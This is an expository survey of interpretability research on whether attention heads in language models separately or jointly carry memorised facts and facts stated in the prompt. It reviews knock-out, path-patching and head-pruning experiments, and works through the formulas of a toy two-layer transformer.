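# How attention heads carry both contextual and memorised knowledge in language models

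## Conflicting knowledge and what an attention head does

A language model can draw a fact from parametric knowledge, or memory, which it stored in its weights during training, or from contextual knowledge, which the prompt states. Usually the two agree, or only one is relevant to the question. A knowledge conflict arises when the prompt states one answer and the model has memorised another. This happens routinely in systems that fetch documents and paste them into the prompt. No general rule determines which source should prevail, because a fetched document may correct a fact that has become outdated since training, or it may be wrong. Much of the research on how models resolve such conflicts concerns attention heads, the components that carry information from one place in a text to another.

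### One question in three forms

Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, ask a model the same question in three ways. The clean prompt is "The name of the capital city of France is", and the model supplies the next word. The substitution conflict adds a short false sentence, "The name of the capital city of France is Beijing", before the clean prompt. The coherent conflict is a fluent paragraph that presents Beijing as the heart of France and describes its landmarks and its place in French politics and commerce. It ends with the question and the opening words of an answer, "The capital city of France is".

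They did the same for six sets of facts, each with roughly 200 to 500 items, and counted how often the model gave the true answer. These are the percentages for Gemma-2b, a small open model from Google:

| Prompt | Capitals | Languages | Sports | Authors | Founders | Headquarters | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 94.1 | 96.9 | 93.4 | 73.0 | 47.0 | 64.2 | 78.1 |
| Substitution conflict | 15.1 | 23.5 | 18.1 | 7.7 | 2.7 | 0.7 | 11.3 |
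| Coherent conflict | 1.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 |

One false sentence removes about six-sevenths of the correct answers, and a coherent paragraph removes nearly all of them. Llama 2, a larger model from Meta, retained 25.9% under substitution but also fell to 0.2% under the coherent paragraph.

The fall from 11.3% to 0.2% may be due to repetition as well as coherence. Gemma here is a base model, trained only to continue text, and repeating a sentence is often the most likely continuation. The France paragraph names Beijing three times, while the substitution names it once. The score also counts only true answers, so it doesn't show what share of the wrong answers came from the prompt, although Li and colleagues describe answers from the prompt as almost inevitable for coherent conflicts.

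### The sum inside a head

A transformer, the architecture behind these models, splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token position a vector. The vector then passes up through a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads and one MLP, a small feed-forward network that works on each position separately. Every head and every MLP adds its output to the vector at that position, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the residual stream. For position *i* at layer *l*, leaving out some rescaling steps:

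$$x_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

Here *a* is the summed output of the layer's heads, and *m* is the output of its MLP. A later component can cancel an earlier contribution only by adding the negative of that contribution.

The model predicts the next token from the vector at the last position, which holds the word "is" in the France prompts. An MLP uses only the vector at its own position, so "France" and "Beijing" can affect the answer only if attention heads move information from those words' positions to the last one, directly or in stages.

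Elhage and colleagues split the work of a head into two circuits. The QK circuit compares the vector at the current position with the vector at each position up to and including it, and turns the comparisons into attention weights, which are positive and sum to one. The OV circuit is a fixed matrix that transforms whatever the head takes from a position before adding it to the residual stream. With *N* as the last position, the head's output there is

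$$h_N = \sum_{j \le N} A_{N,j}\, W_{OV}\, x_j$$

where $A_{N,j}$ is the attention weight on position *j* and $W_{OV}\,x_j$ the OV-transformed vector from that position.

The terms in this formula can favour different answers. Suppose a head puts weight 0.6 on "Beijing", 0.3 on "France" and 0.1 on tokens that contribute nothing. Before weighting, the OV circuit's output from the vector at "Beijing" adds 4 points to the answer "Beijing" and none to "Paris", while its output from the vector at "France" adds 5 points to "Paris" and 1 to "Beijing". The head then adds 0.6 × 4 + 0.3 × 1 = 2.7 points to "Beijing" and 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 to "Paris". If the first two weights are swapped, the same OV circuit gives 1.8 points to "Beijing" and 3.0 to "Paris". A single position could also supply both answers, because its vector is a sum of everything that earlier layers added there.

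This arithmetic shows only what a head could do. Experiments are needed to establish whether trained heads do it, and there are reasons to expect limits. The OV circuit passes every vector through a narrow space, often of 64 or 128 dimensions, while the residual stream may have thousands. The attention weights also sum to one, so more weight on "Beijing" leaves less for "France".

### Induction and factual recall

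Two basic operations can produce the rival answers. One is induction, a form of copying in which the model finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and promotes whatever came after it. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) illustrates it with the name "Nathan", which GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, splits into "N" and "athan". After "N", the model normally spreads probability over several endings, but "athan" becomes far more likely if "Nathan" has already appeared in the text.

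In its simplest form, induction uses two heads in different layers. At the position of "athan", a head in the earlier layer attends one step back and adds a vector that marks the preceding token as "N". At the second "N", a head in the later layer matches the current token against those marks, so it attends to "athan", and its OV circuit raises that token's score. The operation doesn't require knowledge of the words, and Elhage and colleagues saw it work on repeated strings of random tokens. Induction can easily act on both kinds of France conflict, because the final words of the prompt repeat earlier ones that were followed directly by "Beijing".

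Real induction heads are more complicated than this simple account. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested it on two such heads in a small two-layer model and found that it explained 28.2% of their effect. Adding more routes into the heads raised this to 73.5%. Some of these routes were included because one head also raises the score of any token that is likely to recur once it has appeared.

In factual recall, a model takes the answer from its weights. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) traces this process in GPT-2 and the larger GPT-J, using prompts that each model completed correctly, and describes three steps. First, early MLPs add many related attributes to the vector at the last token of the subject (e.g. "France"). Information about the relation (e.g. "capital city") then reaches the final position. Finally,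 attention heads in the upper layers extract the attribute that fits the relation and add it to the vector at the final position.

To test the first step, they set the outputs of ten consecutive layers to zero at the subject's last token in GPT-2. Doing this to the early MLPs cut the share of subject-related words among the vector's top 50 readings by about 88%, while doing it to the attention outputs cut it by less than 30%. To test the last step, they checked whether the top token in any layer's attention output matched the model's final answer. It did for 68.2% of queries in GPT-2, compared with 31.3% for MLP outputs. For 30.2% of these extractions, they also found a responsible head whose own weights link the subject to the answer. So heads do more than carry facts that MLPs hold, and a link such as France to Paris may lie partly in a head's OV circuit.

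Li and colleagues build their theory of knowledge conflict on these two operations. On a clean prompt, only recall produces an answer. When the prompt conflicts with memorised knowledge, the two operations each produce an answer and add it to the same vector at the last position.

### Scores and interventions

At the end of a run, the model multiplies the last vector by an "unembedding" matrix, which gives every candidate token a score, its logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. These probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so researchers often report a logit difference, here the logit of "Paris" minus that of "Beijing". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, used this measure on sentences that introduce two people, say Mary and John, and stop just before naming the person John gives something to, so the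 next word should be "Mary". GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, gave the right name a logit 3.56 higher than the wrong one on average, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1. Yet the right name's probability averaged only 49%, because most of the rest went to words that were neither name. Since the logit difference compares only two answers, it doesn't show whether one rose or the other fell, or whether a third answer overtook both.

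Since the last vector is a sum, we can also apply the unembedding matrix to one head's output alone. This gives each token a score, the amount by which that head directly raises or lowers the token's logit. *Summing Up the Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) also split each head's scores by source position, following the terms of the formula above. In Pythia-2.8b, an open research model, the paper found heads whose scores came overwhelmingly from the subject of a factual prompt, heads whose scores came from the relation, and "mixed heads" with a substantial share from each. Each mixed head therefore adds two separable contributions, but the prompts contained no false statements, so both contributions belong to ordinary recall.

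Token scores omit any effect a head has through later components, and the final rescaling step makes them approximate. Geva and colleagues add that such readings are least reliable in early layers. Chughtai and colleagues acknowledge that the split by source position is also limited, because in longer prompts information moves between tokens before a head picks it up. This could affect even the substitution prompt. Its second "France" comes after "Beijing", so the vector at that position may contain information about the false answer, and a contribution from "France" may not come from memory alone.

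To learn whether a component matters to the answer, researchers change it and run the model again. A knock-out sets its output to zero. Li and colleagues treat this as one case of scaling, in which they multiply the output of a component *M* by a number α and measure the average change in the probability of an answer *y*:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[P(y \mid x, M \to \alpha M) - P(y \mid x)\big]$$

Setting α to 0 knocks out the component, values above 1 strengthen it, and negative values reverse it. The answer *y* can be either the memorised one or the one in the prompt, so the same intervention yields two measurements.

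A knock-out captures indirect effects that token scores miss, but it measures a net effect. Removing the invented head from earlier, with its weights of 0.6 and 0.3, lowers the logit for "Beijing" by 2.7 points and the logit for "Paris" by 1.5. If nothing later in the model reacts, "Paris" gains 1.2 points relative to "Beijing". The logit difference alone would show that the head promoted the prompt's answer on balance, but not that it also supported "Paris".

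Zero is also an unusual output for a head, and later layers may depend on the head's average output. Wang and colleagues found that replacing a head's output with zero gave noisy results, so they used its mean output over a reference set of prompts instead. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) lists other substitutes, including the head's output on a different prompt and a constant chosen to do the least damage. The choice of substitute can change the result, and so can the size of the perturbation. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026), a study of a vision model, therefore compares each intervention with other perturbations of equal size at the same place.

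A harder problem is that the rest of the model may compensate for a knocked-out head. When Wang and colleagues knocked out the heads that normally copy the right name to the output, other heads that had not been copying it began to do so. Researchers call this self-repair, and it means that a small effect from knocking out a head is weak evidence that the head was not contributing.

In path patching, the researcher runs the model on an original prompt and an altered one, then repeats the original run with one head's output replaced by its output from the altered run. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) notes that, unlike plain activation patching, path patching restricts the routes through which the replacement can act. In the version that Wang and colleagues used to find direct effects on the answer, the other heads keep their original outputs, so the change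 reaches the logits only along the residual stream and through MLPs. This method identified a handful of late heads. Patching three of them sharply lowered the correct name's lead, while patching two others raised it, which means that those two had been reducing the lead.

Path patching detects different things depending on how the two prompts differ. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues gave GPT-2 small a phrase that ended in a number and a hyphen, after which the model produced another number 88.1% of the time. Adding noise to the input of one head cut that to 82.5%. Patching in the same head's output for a different number left it at 88.0%, which is consistent with the head signalling that a number is present but not which number it is. Likewise, in a prompt about France, swapping "Beijing" for "Tokyo" in the altered version should expose heads that carry the prompt's answer, but could miss a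 head that retrieves Paris from "France", because "France" appears in both versions.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also state that path patching supports claims only about the prompts tested, and that a set of paths can be sufficient for a behaviour without including every path the model uses. Patching and removal can also give conflicting results when components are redundant. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) shows in an idealised model that patching any one of several redundant components can flip the output, while removing any one of them leaves it unchanged.

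### Three accounts

Researchers have interpreted results from these tools in three ways. The first is that each source of knowledge has its own heads, with memory heads promoting the memorised answer and context heads promoting the answer in the prompt. Li and colleagues argue instead that the most influential heads contribute to both, which they call the superposition of contextual information and parametric memory, or CP superposition. The third interpretation, based on the hypothesis of attention superposition, is that the whole head is the wrong unit to study, because units of attention are spread across several heads and one head holds parts of several units. The points in dispute are whether heads keep their roles when the form of the conflict changes, whether the effects of changing several heads add up, and how much heads determine the answer.

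## The view that memory and context have separate heads

If memory and context each have their own heads, changing the right ones should push a model towards either the memorised answer or the one given in the context. Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) reported in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* that changing a single head could do this.

### A single memory head

Yu and colleagues used substitution conflicts, putting a false statement such as "The capital of Poland is London" before the question "What is the capital of Poland?" They made 62,992 prompts by combining 248 countries with one another's capitals. The model generated a full sentence for each prompt. For the Poland example, they counted the answer as memorised if the sentence contained "Warsaw" and as in-context if it contained "London".

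They first examined how often each fact occurs in the training data. The Pythia models' training text, the Pile, is public, so they could search its 210 million documents for every country and city. Models gave the memorised answer more often for countries that the Pile mentions often. The models also copied the false city less often when that city was common in the Pile, so a prompt could get them to answer Palikir, the capital of Micronesia, more easily than Beijing. Larger models relied more on memory, and this preference appeared first for the most frequently mentioned countries. Stronger storage of well-known facts would explain the effect of the country's frequency but not the effect of the false city's frequency, which has no bearing on how well a model has stored Poland's capital.

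The frequency effect doesn't hold for every model. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, repeated the test on 31 models, using a general estimate of word frequency because most developers don't publish their training data. The country's frequency had a clear effect in 17 of them, but almost none in Qwen3-32B, the largest model tested. They suggest that a model trained on far more text may store even rare facts firmly, although their estimate may also be a poor match for Qwen's training data.

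To find the heads responsible, Yu and colleagues took 100 prompts that Pythia-1.4b had answered from memory and 100 that it had answered from the prompt. They applied the unembedding matrix to the output of each of the model's 384 heads and took the difference between the resulting scores for the two cities. The heads' roles varied between batches of prompts, but some heads consistently favoured the same kind of answer. The researchers then scaled each of these candidates' outputs by multiplying its value vectors by a factor α, and kept the memory head and the context head with the strongest effects.

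The memory head was head 7 in layer 15 (15.7). Before any intervention, Pythia-1.4b gave the prompt's answer 26% of the time and the memorised answer 43% of the time. With a negative α for head 15.7, chosen on the 200 sample prompts, these figures became 86.2% and 4% on the full set. Strengthening the same head raised memorised answers only to 50%, while strengthening the context head raised in-context answers by about 12 points. Yu and colleagues suggest that MLPs also store facts, so changing attention alone may not be enough to restore the memorised answer.

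The best value of α on the sample prompts was −0.7, which reversed the head's normal effect. The jump to 86.2% therefore shows that the head's output separates the two answers well, but not how many memorised answers depend on the head in normal use. The intervention also changed the form of the model's sentences. The number of answers beginning with "The capital of" and the country's name rose from 7,961 to 57,440, and 92% of those 57,440 ended with the prompt's city. Once a model has begun to repeat the prompt's sentence, induction favours the same ending, so part of the effect may come from a greater tendency to copy whole sentences. Yu and colleagues propose something similar but didn't test it.

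Reversing head 15.7 also removed the effect of training frequency, making in-context answers about equally common for rare and frequent countries. Strengthening the context head did not remove this effect. We would expect this difference if the memorised capital reaches the output mainly through head 15.7. But this evidence is weaker than it looks, because once memorised answers have fallen to 4%, they can't vary much with frequency.

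The memory head's weights give a better idea of what it contains. Yu and colleagues decomposed its OV matrix into the directions in which it writes most strongly, then translated each direction into tokens. One direction gave "Italian", "Italy", "Naples" and "pasta", and another gave "Greek" and "Athens". The context head's matrix showed no such clusters. They concluded that the memory head, 15.7, holds geographical information rather than a general preference for true statements. When they scaled the same heads by the same factors on CounterFact, a dataset of facts on many topics, both memorised and in-context answers became less common and invalid answers became more common.

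At least one other head besides 15.7 can have this effect. Using a different sample of prompts, they found head 11.11, which gave similar results when scaled but had weights that were harder to interpret.

### From layers down to heads

In *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) looked for memory heads and context heads in GPT-2 XL, which has 1,200 heads, and GPT-J. They started with whole layers and narrowed the search to individual heads. For each model, they kept only the questions it answered correctly when the prompt contained no false statement. In their example, the false statement "The capital of France is Rome" comes before a question about the capital of France.

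They first knocked out attention and MLP blocks, five layers at a time, for one part of the prompt at a time. The parts were the subject, relation or answer in the false sentence, the subject or relation in the question, and the last token. Removing early MLPs changed the probability of the model's answer considerably, while removing late MLPs had little or no effect. At the last token, the attention blocks in the middle and late layers mattered most. This matches Geva and colleagues' account of factual recall.

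The next experiment used Geva and colleagues' extraction rate, which measures how often the top token in a block's output matches the model's final answer. Attention outputs matched the final answer far more often than MLP outputs, mainly in the upper half of GPT-2 XL (layers 24 to 48). So the attention blocks transfer the winning answer whether it comes from memory or from the prompt.

To find out where attention gets each answer, the researchers stopped the last token from attending to one part of the prompt at a time, over windows of nine layers. Information about the question arrived first, with the relation ("capital") before the subject ("France"). In later layers, when GPT-2 XL was answering "Paris", blocking attention to "Rome" in the false sentence made "Paris" more likely, while blocking attention to "France" in the same sentence made it less likely. Anything this first "France"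 contributes must come from memory, because the word precedes "Rome" and its vector can't contain information about later words.

In the fourth experiment, the prompt contained both a true statement and a false one. GPT-2 XL gave the memorised answer 97.6% of the time, but it no longer relied on the subject to recall it and instead copied "Paris" from the true statement. Memorised and contextual answers can therefore coincide, and how the model produces "Paris" depends on whether the word is in the prompt. This is a problem for any method that identifies a memory head only by the answer it promotes.

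The last two experiments concern individual heads. Jin and colleagues estimated how sensitive the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts a given answer, is to the output of each head *h*:

$$I_h(D) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D}\left|\,H_h^{\top}\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(y \mid x)}{\partial H_h}\right|$$

Here $H_h$ is the head's output and $\mathcal{L}$ the loss for answer $y$. On prompts that the model had answered from memory, they computed this with the memorised answer as $y$, then with the prompt's answer as $y$, and subtracted the second value from the first. They classed heads with a large difference as memory heads. They identified context heads by doing the same calculation in reverse on prompts that the model had answered from the context. Both kinds appeared in the middle and late layers.

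For the final check, Jin and colleagues took the 5% of heads with the highest memory scores, the 5% with the highest context scores and a random 5% for comparison (60 heads per group in GPT-2 XL). They then measured how often each head's top token was the memorised answer or the prompt's answer. Memory heads extracted mostly memorised answers, while context heads extracted mostly those in the prompt. They conclude that a conflict arises late in the model, when the two sets of heads add inconsistent information to the last position.

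These experiments show clearly that heads differ in which answer they favour, but they are less suited to showing that no important head serves both answers. Suppose one head has a sensitivity of 10 for the memorised answer and 9 for the prompt's, while another has 2 and 0. The subtraction gives the first head a score of 1 and the second a score of 2, so the second ranks higher even though the first matters more to both answers. The extraction rate has a similar limit, because a head has only one top token per prompt and can't count as extracting both answers at once.

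### Pruning heads with PH3

Jin and colleagues turned these findings into Pruning Head via PatH PatcHing (PH3), a method for controlling which source a model uses. They replaced the gradient scores with path patching because gradients mix a head's own contribution with the influence of other heads. To score how much a head supports the prompt's answer, they made an altered prompt by replacing "Rome" with a placeholder for an unknown word. They then patched in the head's output from that prompt, holding all other heads fixed, and measured how much this reduced the lead of the prompt's answer over the memorised one.

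With $a_c$ as the prompt's answer and $a_m$ as the memorised one, the score is

$$S_c(h) = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\big(P(a_c) - P(a_m)\big) - \big(P_h(a_c) - P_h(a_m)\big)\Big]$$

where *P* is the model's output for an answer in the original run and $P_h$ its output in the patched run. If the prompt's answer leads by 0.30 normally and by 0.10 after patching, the head scores 0.20 and supports the prompt. If the lead grows to 0.45, the head scores −0.15, because its normal output was holding the prompt's answer back. The score for memory reverses the two answers, and the altered prompt hides the country's name in both sentences instead of hiding "Rome".

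PH3 prunes the heads with the lowest context scores to make a model rely more on the prompt, and the heads with the lowest memory scores to make it rely more on memory. The method doesn't change any weights. Jin and colleagues used 200 development examples to choose the share of heads to prune from six options between 1% and 15%, and 5% usually worked well.

They tested PH3 on eight models, from OPT-1.3B to LLaMA2-13B. On world capitals, pruning heads to favour memory raised the average share of memorised answers from 49.7% to 93.7%, and pruning heads to favour context raised the average share of the prompt's answers from 50.3% to 88.8%.

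Instructing the models to rely on memory and ignore the context backfired in all eight, reducing memorised answers to an average of 20.8%. Instructing them to use the context worked almost as well as pruning, with an average of 85.3%, and combining the instruction with pruning reached 98.4%. PH3's advantage over an instruction is therefore much larger when the aim is to restore memory.

The same heads also had an effect beyond the prompts used to find them. Jin and colleagues scored heads only on world capitals, then tested the pruned models on three other relations and on capitals with the false claim rewritten as a longer document. These are average percentages, calculated from their results for each model:

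| Test set | Memory use, before and after pruning for memory | Context use, before and after pruning for context |
|---|---|---|
| Capitals, one sentence | 49.7 → 93.7 | 50.3 → 88.8 |
| Capitals, document | 62.3 → 88.2 | 39.6 → 69.2 |
| Official languages | 27.2 → 71.2 | 72.7 → 86.7 |
| Countries of cities | 37.5 → 54.7 | 62.5 → 87.6 |
| Continents of countries | 28.4 → 54.9 | 71.5 → 79.5 |

The figure for memory use with documents covers seven models, because the published columns for OPT-2.7B appear to be swapped.

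Every average rose, but some models gained little or nothing. Pruning for memory left Pythia-6.9B almost unchanged when naming the country a city is in (41.8% compared with 41.3%). In OPT-1.3B, pruning for context reduced the share of answers about continents taken from the prompt, from 80.8% to 44.1%. Memorised answers also fell, to 1.6%, so more than half of the model's answers came from neither source.

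Jin and colleagues take the transfer as evidence of "universal memory and context heads". That conflicts with Yu and colleagues, who found that their memory head was specific to geography. But all the relations in the table concern places, so the results would look much the same if PH3 had found heads specific to geography.

The only test on wider topics used 1,000 questions from Natural Questions, an open-domain dataset, together with five retrieved passages for each. At least one of the five was relevant. The table gives recall, which measures whether the model produced the correct answer:

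| Method | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J | OPT-2.7B | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 45.6 | 54.8 | 51.4 | – |
| Instruction to use the context | 47.6 | 57.4 | 54.1 | 2.4 |
| PH3, 3% of heads pruned | 52.2 | 58.6 | 55.4 | 4.8 |
| PH3, 5% of heads pruned | 49.4 | 56.3 | 54.0 | 2.6 |
| PH3, 3% pruned, with the instruction | 54.0 | 59.6 | 56.7 | 6.2 |

Jin and colleagues report a gain of 6.2 points from pruning and the instruction together. Pruning alone added 4.8 points. The topics were far from world capitals, so this gain favours the idea that some of these heads are general. Scores were lower at 5%, which suggests that pruning more heads begins to remove something useful.

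### Supporting a fact by suppressing its rival

A head can favour "Paris" over "Rome" by raising the score of "Paris" or by lowering that of "Rome". Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) found in *Competition of Mechanisms* that lowering the other answer's score matters more in GPT-2 small. Their prompts come from CounterFact and have the form "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". They traced the scores of the true and false answers in GPT-2 small and Pythia-6.9B, using 10,000 prompts per model. GPT-2 small preferred the false answer in 96% of cases.

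The two scores diverged mainly after the fifth of GPT-2 small's 12 layers, and attention blocks contributed more to the difference than MLPs did. A few heads accounted for most of the effect. Heads L9H6, L9H9, L10H0 and L10H10 (L is the layer, H the head) strongly favoured the copied answer, while L10H7 and L11H10 provided about 70% of the heads' total support for the true answer.

All of these heads attended mainly to the false answer in the prompt, including the two that favoured the true one. Those two, L10H7 and L11H10, each lowered the score of "Google" by about 1.1 points but didn't raise the score of "Apple", so they favoured the true answer without retrieving the fact. *Copy Suppression (2023)* also describes these two heads lowering the score of a token that the model is already about to repeat. The heads back each other up. When L10H7 is absent, the repeated token keeps a high score,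 and L11H10 then suppresses it more strongly.

Ortu and colleagues removed the two heads together from GPT-2 small, which cut the share of true answers from 4.13% to 0.65%. When they instead multiplied the heads' attention to the false answer by five, the model gave the true answer in about 50% of cases. This meant changing only two of the 33,264 attention values. In Pythia-6.9B, the same change to three heads raised the share of true answers from 30% to about 50%.

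Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues repeated the work in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025) and found a flaw in the data. The dataset should have contained only facts that the model knew, but GPT-2 small's top prediction was correct for just 5,179 of the 10,000 prompts. After they filtered the prompts properly, the main result still held, with true answers rising from 5% to 46%.

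They also gave GPT-2 small the same facts as questions, so that it could no longer finish a repeated sentence. Without any intervention, the model gave the true answer about half the time. Strengthening the two heads removed 1,996 false answers but added only 593 true ones. Most of the other removed answers were replaced by ones that were neither the true answer nor the false one. This is strong evidence that the heads suppress copying and do little to aid recall.

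The effect was also narrow. In GPT-2 small, strengthening the heads put the true answer ahead in only three categories, covering vehicles, computers and telecommunications. Prompts about vehicles and computers often name products such as the "Honda Aviator", so the subject already contains the answer. In Llama 3.1 8B, a newer model, Dotsinski and colleagues found one head that strongly favoured the false answer but no clearly dominant head for the true one. Changing the most influential heads raised the share of true answers only from 15% to 22%. They say that either the heads are less specialised in this model or the method fails to find the specialised ones.

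Suppression may also account for part of PH3's success. Its context score compares prompts that differ only in the word "Rome". A head that retrieves "Paris" from "France" should produce almost the same output for both prompts, and so score near zero. The lowest scores should go to heads that lower the logit of "Rome" when it appears in the prompt, as L10H7 and L11H10 do with "Google". Pruning them would make the model follow the prompt more often while leaving recall intact. Head 15.7 in Pythia-1.4b could also be suppressing an answer, since a head that normally lowers the logit of "London" would raise it once reversed. The difference between two logits can't show whether a head promotes one answer or suppresses the other.

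The evidence for real recall is better for GPT-2 small's head L9H8. *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models (2024)* reports that the head's OV matrix produces some capital cities even when the input is only the initial vector for a country's name. The strongest form of the separate-heads view would therefore need at least three kinds of head: those that retrieve a fact, those that copy the prompt's answer and those that suppress copying.

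### Later support and the authors' reservations

More recent work supports part of the separation. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads (2026)* identified heads that retrieve information from a text and then removed them. Retrieval from context became much worse, but accuracy on facts from memory, such as which country Paris is in, stayed close to normal, so models can evidently recall these facts without those heads. However, the questions involved no conflict between context and memory. Removing the heads with the lowest retrieval scores also left recall intact, so the experiment didn't locate any memory heads.

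A similar division appears in models that process images. *When Seeing Overrides Knowing (2025)* found that a small set of heads in the upper layers resolves conflicts between an image and what the model has memorised. But in these models attention tends to favour the image while MLPs reinforce memorised knowledge, which means that much of the influence of memorised knowledge comes from outside the heads.

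The researchers who proposed separate heads qualified the claim. Jin and colleagues write that the heads "may serve in a mutually exclusive capacity" during conflicts. They add that memory and context heads may have other functions, that units more basic than a head may be involved, and that they haven't examined how pruning affects a model's other abilities. Yu and colleagues state in a footnote that head 15.7 may do more than promote memorised capitals, and that other heads may promote them too. They expect different components to do this in different tasks. Ortu and colleagues caution that their prompts are simple and that scores read from intermediate layers can misrepresent a component's importance.

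L10H0 in GPT-2 small is an example of a head with more than one function. Ortu and colleagues list it among the heads that promote the copied answer, but *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* finds that it also carries the country's name to the final position when the model recalls a capital from memory.

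## The view that the same heads carry both

If Li and colleagues are right about CP superposition, it is more typical than unusual for an influential head to have two functions, as L10H0 does. But they describe CP superposition in two ways, and each description needs different evidence.

### Two readings of the claim

The paper's abstract states that influential heads "simultaneously contribute to both memory and context". On this reading, when a prompt says that France's capital is Beijing, the same head raises the logits of both "Beijing", the answer in the prompt, and "Paris", the memorised answer. Section 3 says instead that the roles of components "depend on the inputs they receive". On that reading, a head may promote only one of the two answers at a time, depending on the prompt.

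Neither reading implies the other. A head that adds 2 points to each answer in every conflict carries both without switching. If a head instead adds 3 points only to "Paris" after a one-sentence conflict and 3 points only to "Beijing" after a paragraph, it switches but doesn't carry both. A head can also do both. The invented head described earlier always raised both answers, but the one it raised more changed when its two main attention weights swapped.

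Both readings cause problems for a method like PH3, which prunes whole heads. If a head carries both answers at once, pruning it to weaken one also weakens the other. If it switches between them, a list of context heads made from one kind of prompt may be wrong for another. Fouilhé and colleagues take the claim to mean switching. They credit Li and colleagues with showing that memory heads and context heads can exchange roles when the degree of conflict changes slightly, and infer that changing a single head may not steer a model reliably. Li and colleagues' knock-outs on Gemma also bear mainly on switching, because they compare the same components across different kinds of prompt. Li and colleagues' theory gives the clearest support for the simultaneous reading.

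### A transformer with one shared head

The theory concerns a transformer small enough to write out by hand, with two layers, one attention head in each and no MLPs. Li and colleagues took most of the design from *Birth of a Transformer* (Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues, 2023), a paper on how a small model learns to balance general statistics against patterns specific to one text.

The vocabulary consists of subjects, their answers, filler words and one query token, *q*. The model has to learn two tasks:

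- In factual recall, a prompt of *T* tokens contains one subject *s* among fillers and ends in *q*. The correct next token is the answer that belongs to *s*. A single token stands for a whole question, such as "France, capital", and its answer is "Paris".
- In induction, *q* appears once early in the prompt, followed by some filler *b*, and again at the end. The correct next token is *b*.

Both kinds of prompt end in the same token, so the last token doesn't distinguish the two tasks. Similarly, in the France prompts, "is" comes before both the false answer and the gap the model has to fill.

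The head in layer one attends to the preceding token, as in the simple account of induction. Its OV circuit is a random matrix that maps that token's vector to a new direction. After layer one, the position of *b* therefore contains the vector for *b* and a vector in this new direction, which marks *q* as the preceding token.

The head in layer two does the rest. Let φ(*x*) be the vector for token *x*, φ′(*x*) the mark that layer one makes from it, and μ(*x*) the direction that raises the logit of *x*. The head's two circuits are then

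$$W_{QK} = C_1\,\phi'(q)\,\phi(q)^\top + C_2 \sum_{s} \phi(s)\,\phi(q)^\top$$

$$W_{OV} = C_3 \sum_{k} \mu(k)\,\phi(k)^\top + C_4 \sum_{s} \mu(\text{answer to } s)\,\phi(s)^\top$$

where *s* runs over the subjects and *k* over the fillers. Each product of two vectors works like an entry in a lookup table. In the QK circuit, the $C_1$ entry gives an attention score of $C_1$ to any position with the mark for *q*, and the $C_2$ entries give a score of $C_2$ to any subject. In the OV circuit, the $C_3$ entries copy a filler to the output, while the $C_4$ entries convert a subject into its answer. Each circuit is thus the sum of an induction part and a recall part.

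This works because each part is inactive when the prompt contains nothing for it to match. A recall prompt has no earlier *q*, so no position carries the mark and most of the extra attention goes to the subject. An induction prompt has no subject, so most of the extra attention goes to the marked position. For example, with *T* = 20, $C_1$ = 4, $C_2$ = 2 and $C_3$ = $C_4$ = 10, the correct token has a logit of about 2.80 in recall and 7.42 in induction, while the other fillers in the prompt stay below 0.4. Larger coefficients would widen these margins.

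### When the prompt wins

Li and colleagues create a conflict by putting both triggers in one prompt, an earlier *q* followed by *b* and, somewhere else, a subject. Neither training task contains such a prompt. Now both parts of the QK circuit find a match. The softmax raises *e* to the power of each attention score and divides by the total. The marked position contributes $e^{C_1}$ to that total and the subject $e^{C_2}$, while each of the other *T* − 2 positions has a score of zero and contributes 1. Multiplying each share of attention by the strength of the matching OV entry gives the two logits:

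$$\text{context} = \frac{C_3\,e^{C_1}}{e^{C_1}+e^{C_2}+T-2} \qquad \text{memory} = \frac{C_4\,e^{C_2}}{e^{C_1}+e^{C_2}+T-2}$$

The denominators are equal, so the prompt's answer wins when $e^{C_1}C_3 > e^{C_2}C_4$.

With the values above, $e^{4}$ is about 54.6, $e^{2}$ is about 7.4, and the total is 80.0. The prompt's answer gets 68.3% of the attention and a logit of about 6.83. The subject gets 9.2%, which gives the memorised answer a much lower logit of about 0.92. Raising $C_2$ to 4.5 increases the subject's contribution to 90.0 and the total to 162.6. The memorised answer then has the higher logit, at about 5.54, while the logit for the prompt's answer drops to about 3.36.

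The attention scores matter more than the OV entries because they appear as exponents. With the other coefficients at their original values, the memorised answer has the higher logit once $C_2$ passes 4. Strengthening the OV entries for recall instead would require raising $C_4$ from 10 to about 74 to get the same result. A longer prompt lowers both logits but doesn't change which is higher. At *T* = 200, the original coefficients give logits of 2.10 for the contextual answer and 0.28 for the memorised one.

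This head fits the simultaneous reading because it adds to both logits on every conflict prompt. It fits the switching reading less well. Training fixes the coefficients, and if they are the same for every subject and filler, the same side wins every conflict. Roles can switch only if the coefficients differ between facts or if something changes the vectors that reach the head. For example, without the marks from layer one, the induction part would have nothing to match and the head would only recall.

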